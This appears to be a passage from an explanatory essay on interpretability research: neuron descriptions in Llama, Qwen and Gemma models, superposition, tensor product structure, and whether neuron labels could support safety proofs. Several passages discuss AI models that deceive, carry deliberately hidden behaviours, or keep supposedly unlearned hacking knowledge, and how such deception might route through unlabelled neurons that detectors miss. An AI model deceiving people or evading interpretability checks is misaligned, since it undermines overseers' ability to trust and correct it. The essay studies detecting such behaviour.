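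One neuron in Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, pushes the model towards the word "John". It fires both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so it appears to mix two unrelated subjects if judged only by its inputs. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, so researchers interpreting neurons don't need a separate dictionary for each layer.

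Facts turned out to be spread over many neurons, and making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so it may be possible to interpret how a model stores a fact even if it isn't stored in one place.

Even if the neurons are orderly, the residual stream may not be. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that superposition would create too much noise if it occurred everywhere, but that information needs to be compressed much more in the residual stream than in the neurons. If she's right, people could know what each neuron adds to the stream and still struggle to interpret the sum.

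The evidence from real brains is less clear. UA.News' *Most neurons in the mouse cortex found to be versatile* describes an analysis of recordings from 43 areas of the mouse cortex, in which most neurons responded to several kinds of information, such as an object's colour and shape. Specialised cells were more common in areas that process the senses. But the analysis looked at what neurons respond to, the same approach that made the "John" neuron look muddled. Researchers can't yet trace what each neuron contributes in a mouse as they can in a language model.

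### How parts fit together

A list of what each neuron means would be a dictionary, and a theory also needs something like grammar. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) looks for this in the form of tensor product representations, a way of storing a structure such as a list as a sum of its parts. The list 4, 7, 2 would become

f₄ ⊗ r₁ + f₇ ⊗ r₂ + f₂ ⊗ r₃

where f₄ is a list of numbers that stands for "4", r₁ stands for "first position", and ⊗ means multiplying every number in one by every number in the other. The network can then store 4, 7, 2 and 2, 7, 4 differently although they have the same parts, and a single rule that exchanges the positions reverses any list of three.

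The researchers replaced networks' internal representations with formulas of this type and found that the networks behaved largely as before. This worked for small networks that handle sequences of letters and for a language model doing arithmetic, logic, coding and ordinary language tasks. Sutton's essay gives little reason to expect this kind of structure. Nobody built it in, but it is simple enough to write down, and a theorem about the formula would cover every list of the same form. However, the tasks were well defined, and a goal such as honesty may not break down into parts and positions as neatly as a list does.

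### What the explanations leave out

Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), measures how much of a model's behaviour its descriptions capture. The model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons. On every token, Tigges and colleagues switched off the 92.2 percent of expert neurons with the weakest activations. The model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9 percent.

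They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe each one in ordinary language. Using only the description, another model could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether a passage would make the neuron fire. This test was fairly easy, because the passages that didn't make it fire were random text. In a harder test, they switched the neuron off and substituted the activations that the description predicted. Where the neuron fires strongly, this repaired 73 percent of the damage that any substitute could have repaired. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons mix unrelated meanings.

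So about a quarter of what a typical strong activation contributes was missing from its description. That may be fine for understanding roughly what a model is doing, but it is a serious problem for a proof, because many small unexplained errors ruined the shortest compact proofs, even for networks that only had to find the largest of four numbers. A description could also leave out the neurons behind a rare but terrible behaviour with almost no effect on the average loss.

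*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the first measurement on 23 open models. It allowed the loss to rise by the same 2.9 percent and counted how many neurons each model needed per token. The table shows the model families without separate experts.

| Family | Smallest and largest model (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
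| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share falls from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rises steeply. inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's figure left out a block of neurons that is always active. With that block included, Goodfire's method kept about 18 percent of the active neurons, not 8 percent, although a better way of choosing them would need only 12 percent.

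An explanation of a single token from the largest Gemma model could therefore involve 286,000 neurons. No person could read it, but AI agents already write the neuron descriptions and could read them too. Combinations of neurons are a bigger obstacle. Nanda gave the Hindustan Times the example of a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world whenever it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which make about 47 billion pairs and far more groups of three.

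### The whole model or a few concepts

People might not need to read everything in a model if they could reliably find the few concepts its goals refer to. Byrnes once sketched a way to do this, which he called lousy but not hopeless. An AI would watch many YouTube videos while people marked the moments that showed human flourishing. A predictor trained on those marks should end up connected to whatever concept of flourishing the AI has, and the AI could then receive reward whenever its thoughts activated the predictor. A reader objected that nobody could tell whether the predictor still tracked flourishing once the AI had become much more capable, and that pictures of happy people might activate it just as well.

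Neurons already work moderately well for finding particular concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons chosen by their descriptions generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using these neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods, and the neurons also helped an auditor discover behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in models. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the training methods seemed to have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it, so a concept may remain in a model even when its detector doesn't respond.

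There may also be a natural place to look for this structure. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) present evidence in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that language models keep a small set of representations available for reporting and flexible reasoning, on top of much more automatic processing. They compare this workspace to the thoughts a person can put into words. A model that reasons step by step about how to deceive someone would probably have to use the workspace, where researchers could catch it, but a habit of cutting corners might never pass through it.

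*I Can See Everything* quotes Cammarata's suggestion that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours can mean, as in a crossword. He expects "deception" to consist of many smaller mechanisms that nobody would know to look for in advance.

How much of a model the labels must cover depends on what people use them for. Developers who rely on training and testing would benefit from any detector that catches bad behaviour their other tests miss, and the detectors of 2026 are already good enough for that. A proof needs more coverage. Even if someone proved that a model never acts while its deception neurons are active, the model could still deceive people through neurons that nobody had labelled, unless the proof also ruled out every other route. To do that, the proof would have to bound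 the effects of everything the labels leave out, including the missing quarter of each description and the 47 billion pairs, though it wouldn't need to name every concept in the model.
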